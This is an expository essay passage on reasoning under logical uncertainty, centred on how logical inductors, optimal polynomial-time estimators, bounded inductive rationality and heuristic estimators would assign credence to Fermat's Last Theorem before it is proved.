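The limits of the prices obey the laws of probability. Every theorem of PA has the limit 1, every sentence that PA refutes has the limit 0, and the limit for a disjunction of two incompatible sentences is the sum of their limits. A reasoner whose credences follow these prices approaches logical omniscience but need not reach it on any day.

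A slow reasoner could also achieve the limits for theorems by giving every sentence a credence of 0 until she finds a proof. Logical inductors can do better by learning to recognize a pattern of theorems before the proofs are found. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be theorems that a program can write down in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of φₙ on day n tends to 1 as n grows, a result they call provability induction. For any margin, such as one cent, the market eventually prices each new φₙ within that margin of $1 by day n. This holds even if the proof of φ₁₀₀₀ is so long that the process will not list it for a million years.

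A trader that keeps finding such theorems underpriced can buy a share in one, wait for the process to list it, and then buy a share in another. It can repeat this forever with no more than about a dollar at risk at any time. The market can prevent this only by learning to price the theorems correctly before the process lists them.

The Fermat rule's conclusions form a sequence of this kind. A program can write them down one after another, and each is an inequality between particular numbers. PA can prove each inequality by calculation, so provability induction applies whether or not PA proves FLT itself. From some day on, the market prices every new inequality close to $1 on the day it comes up. This holds even if the sequence jumps to numbers far too large for the process to have compared their powers by then.

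A reasoner with these credences ends up treating the Fermat rule much as Schechter's aliens do, although the aliens trust it from the start. In a logical inductor, the prices rise because traders who bet on the inequalities keep making money.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare provability induction to Hardy's growing trust in Ramanujan. After verifying enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy becomes confident in new ones whose proofs he cannot yet find. Hlobil uses the same two mathematicians to argue that Hardy could not make Ramanujan's single-step inference by taking his word for it. Both can be right, because Ramanujan's record can justify Hardy in believing a claim without enabling him to infer it from Ramanujan's premises.

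### Digits that look random

Provability induction does not apply to the sentences "the nth digit in some series of very remote positions in pi is a 7", because most of them are false. Another theorem covers sequences like this. It requires that a program can write down the sentences in polynomial time and that PA proves or refutes each one. The proportion of true sentences must also tend to p on every infinite selection from the sequence that can be made in polynomial time, even using the market's prices. (The exact statement allows graded selections that vary continuously with the prices.) Under these conditions, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to p.

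Garrabrant and colleagues choose positions in pi given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that computing the digits is infeasible. If a tenth of these digits are 7s and no polynomial-time method can predict which ones, the prices approach 10 cents. Savage's bettor would then have a principled reason for her credence of 0.1. When the process later works out a particular digit, the price of the sentence about it moves to $0 or $1. The figure of 10 cents depends on the unproven assumption that the digits of pi are unpredictable in this sense.

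The prices can approach 50 cents even if the proportion of truths never settles down. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and each block is all true if its own remote digit of pi is even and all false if it is odd. After a block of a billion truths, nearly all the sentences so far are true, but after a false block ten times as long, most of them are false. In a stronger version of the theorem, the only selections that matter are those with bets spaced out so that the answers to earlier ones are available before many new ones come up. Someone who compared the prices with the proportion of truths on a particular day might think the market badly wrong, although no fast method could have done better.

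### The price of FLT

If PA proves FLT, the deductive process eventually lists the theorem and its price tends to 1. No theorem about logical inductors establishes when the price will get close to 1.

One reason is that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days produces another logical inductor. We could set the price of FLT to $0 for the first billion days and to $1 for the next billion. No trader could make an unlimited profit from these changes, because they last only finitely many days. The criterion therefore permits any credence in FLT on any given day, including 1 for a reasoner who has just learned the Peano axioms and 0 for one who has read Wiles's proof.

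There is also no general method for predicting how long a theorem's price will take to rise. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a computer with such a method could decide which sentences are theorems. For every sentence and every margin, the method would have to calculate a day after which the price must be within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. The computer could then search for a proof of a sentence while checking its price after the calculated days. If the sentence is a theorem, the search would eventually find a proof. If it isn't, its price stays below some limit less than $1, so a check would eventually find the price outside the required margin. Since no computer can decide which sentences are theorems of PA, no computer can calculate these days for every sentence and margin. It may still be possible to find such a day for FLT alone in a particular market, but the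 theory doesn't provide one.

Provability induction does not help with a single sentence. We can turn FLT into a sequence by repeating it every day, but the result then implies only that its price tends to 1. To learn about FLT before it is proved, the market has to generalize from a class of sentences that includes FLT. There are many such classes, including number theory conjectures that have resisted proof for centuries and claims that an equation between powers has no solutions. These classes may contain very different proportions of truths, which is the generality problem again. A logical inductor lets traders bet on all of them, so no class has to be chosen in advance, but the theorems about such bets concern what happens after some unknown day.

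The history of the theorem contains a better pattern, the sequence of claims that FLT holds for each exponent above 2. If PA proves all these claims, a logical inductor eventually becomes confident of the nth claim by day n, however long its proof. A reasoner who had watched mathematicians prove the theorem for exponents up to four million might reasonably have expected it to hold for the next one too. But provability induction does not imply that four million successes are enough to make a logical inductor confident of the next.

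Confidence in the theorem for each exponent also does not guarantee confidence in the theorem as a whole. Suppose PA cannot prove FLT, contrary to what specialists expect. PA cannot refute FLT either, because FLT is true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting price of such a sentence lies strictly between 0 and 1. The market would then eventually price each new instance of the Fermat rule near $1, while the price of FLT converged to a value below $1.

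We know this happens with the consistency of PA. A logical inductor becomes confident that PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most a million characters, or a trillion, or any number given by a computable function of the date. But PA cannot prove its own consistency, so the inductor's credence in "PA is consistent" converges to a number less than 1. Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a good reasoner should become certain of a true generalisation as she sees all its instances. No computable method can do this and also have credences that are logically consistent in the limit. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) continues the search for such limitations in computable inductive logics.

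Market prices can give sensible answers about what would follow if FLT were false. Number theorists after 1986 would have said that some elliptic curves would then not be modular, although in standard logic anything follows from a false mathematical statement. To get the probability that M is false if FLT is false, we divide the price of "FLT and M are both false" by the price of "FLT is false". If both prices are 10 cents, the answer is 1, as Ribet's theorem requires. For an unrelated claim, the answer could be much lower. However, once the price of "FLT is false" is zero, Garrabrant and colleagues set the answer to 1 for every claim, so the method works only while there is some doubt about FLT.

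### Which rules a trader can use without risk

A logical inductor treats modus ponens differently from the Fermat rule. Suppose the market prices p and "if p then q" at 90 cents each and q at 50 cents. A trader sells one share of each premise and buys one share of q, leaving it with $1.30. If both premises are true, the trader pays out $2 and receives $1 for q, so it is 30 cents ahead. In every other world, exactly one premise is true, so the trader pays out $1 and is at least 30 cents ahead. The trader makes this profit without waiting for the deductive process to list anything.

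After a trader buys a share in 13⁵ + 16⁵ ≠ 17⁵, the inequality remains false in some worlds until the process lists it, or lists sentences from which it follows by the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Traders who rely on the Fermat rule therefore take a temporary risk every time, while those who rely on modus ponens take none.

This difference comes from the definition of a world. Garrabrant and colleagues require worlds to obey the rules for "if" and the other connectives, because a computer can check this for any finite set of sentences. A modeller could also require worlds to obey the Fermat rule, which a computer can check too. A trader who relied on that rule would then take no risk. As with the choice of rules in Bjerring and Skipper's logic, the modeller has to decide which steps to take for granted.

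On any single day, a logical inductor may violate even modus ponens by pricing p and "if p then q" at $1 and q at zero. But it cannot make such mistakes forever on a series of premises and conclusions that a program can write down quickly. So the theory gives the concertgoer no reason to draw her conclusion by this evening, just as it would have given a number theorist in 1990 no reason to be certain of FLT by the end of the year.

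The order of the traders also affects the early prices, because earlier traders have more weight. If the first trader bought every instance of the Fermat rule, the inductor would resemble one of Schechter's aliens, with high prices for the inequalities almost from the beginning. The first trader could instead bet that four positive fifth powers never add up to a fifth power, and would lose money when the process listed Lander and Parkin's counterexample. Both orders produce logical inductors, so the criterion gives no reason to call either starting point irrational.

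### A reasoner nobody could run

Although the traders have to be fast, the program that sets the prices can be slow. To set one day's prices, it computes what many traders would do and then searches by brute force for prices that leave them with almost no profit. For each candidate set of prices, it checks every combination of truth values for the sentences in the firm's orders. With 300 sentences, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

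Garrabrant and colleagues give no overall running time, which depends heavily on the order in which the program goes through the traders and the possible prices. They leave that order open. Limiting traders to n² operations, for example, would make the market faster but less able to recognise patterns. They call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and compare it to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method for predicting empirical data, which no computer can run.

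One can fairly object that this is a strange theory of limited reasoners. A number theorist in 1990 could not have carried out even a few days of the algorithm on an interesting set of sentences. If she had a computer that could, she might have done better to use it to search for a proof of FLT. The algorithm also works on whatever sentences the traders mention. It has no way to rank FLT above a trivial sum and work on FLT first, and Savage wanted a theory that accounts for the effort of thinking to cover this kind of choice.

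A defender can answer that Bayesian probability theory is useful even though nobody can follow it exactly. The algorithm proves that a computable reasoner can meet the criterion, and the theorems hold for every reasoner who meets it, including any faster one found later. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, claims only a partial solution. But an ideal that permits any credence on any given day is much harder to apply than the Bayesian one. If a person has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain today, a Bayesian can object at once, while a defender of logical induction can object only if the person keeps making such mistakes.

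### Estimates, decisions and arguments

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel judge a bounded reasoner by her average error on a class of questions. In "Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators" (2016), they start with a probability distribution over questions, such as whether a randomly chosen large number has an even number of prime factors. An estimator is optimal if no other polynomial-time method has a noticeably smaller average squared error as the questions get larger. In one version of the definition, no polynomial-time test can find a pattern in the estimator's mistakes, much as no trader can profit indefinitely from the mistakes of a logical inductor.

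Kosoy and Appel prove that optimal estimators exist for large classes of problems, although in some cases the estimator needs a short hint for each size of question, and nobody may know how to compute it. Because their approach measures performance at each size, it avoids the endless wait for a theorem's price to rise. But one has to specify which questions the reasoner faces and how often. A program that prints "1" is optimal if the only question is whether FLT is true. If FLT is one of a million conjectures, an optimal estimator may get it badly wrong, because a single error makes little difference to the average.

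"A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, deals with choices rather than credences. Its agent faces a series of decisions and considers hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts a reward. The agent must not overestimate its own rewards in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects to get, the agent must test it repeatedly, and may ignore it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the predictions.

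For example, suppose the agent can take 90 cents or a ticket that pays $1 if a particular instance of the Fermat inequality is true. A hypothesis that recommends the ticket and predicts a payoff of $1 is always right, so an agent who gets this choice every day cannot keep taking the 90 cents. The theory also explains why an agent should value Savage's $10 ticket on a remote digit of pi at $1 if such digits are unpredictable. The agent will have tried many such tickets. Unlike a logical inductor, this agent needs credences only about what it has to decide. But the requirements still concern an infinite series of decisions, so an agent who has to stake everything on FLT once can choose either way without violating them.

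A theory of single statements needs something other than a record of past success, and "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" (2022), by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, starts from arguments. When mathematicians know nothing about how two quantities are related, they often estimate the average of the product by multiplying the averages. The estimate of how many solutions Fermat's equation should have depends on an assumption like this, which the three researchers call the presumption of independence. Unlike a step in a proof, it can be revised when someone points out a connection between the quantities.

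They define a heuristic estimator as a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments and returns an estimate. Starting from the presumption of independence, it might estimate that Fermat's equation with exponent 3 has infinitely many solutions. If we then added Euler's argument that any solution would lead to a smaller one, it should return zero. The estimate depends only on the arguments it is given, so it could describe what a number theorist in 1990 should have thought about FLT given the considerations she knew.

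Christiano, Neyman and Xu list properties that such an estimator should have. For example, its estimate for the sum of two quantities should equal the sum of its estimates for each. They found no candidate with all the properties they wanted, and their main open question is whether one exists. One difficulty is that people can choose arguments selectively. If half of a million numbers are 1 and the rest are −1, someone could make a naive estimator overestimate their total by pointing out only the positive ones, even though each argument would be correct.

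In 2025 Neyman, who works at the Alignment Research Center, proposed a conjecture about when a surprising mathematical fact must have an explanation. It concerns reversible circuits, which scramble strings of 3n bits without losing information. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and a random output ends in n zeros with probability 1/2ⁿ, so about 2ⁿ of these inputs should produce outputs that also end in n zeros. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if a circuit had no such inputs. Neyman conjectured that every circuit without them has a reasonably short explanation that a polynomial-time program can check, and that the same program would reject every supposed explanation for at least 99 per cent of random circuits.

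The conjecture is unproved and does not apply directly to Fermat's equation, but it bears on how far anyone could trust a heuristic estimator. For cubes, Euler's argument corrects the estimate. If other coincidences in arithmetic could occur without an explanation short enough to find, even a perfect heuristic estimator given every available argument might remain confident of something false.
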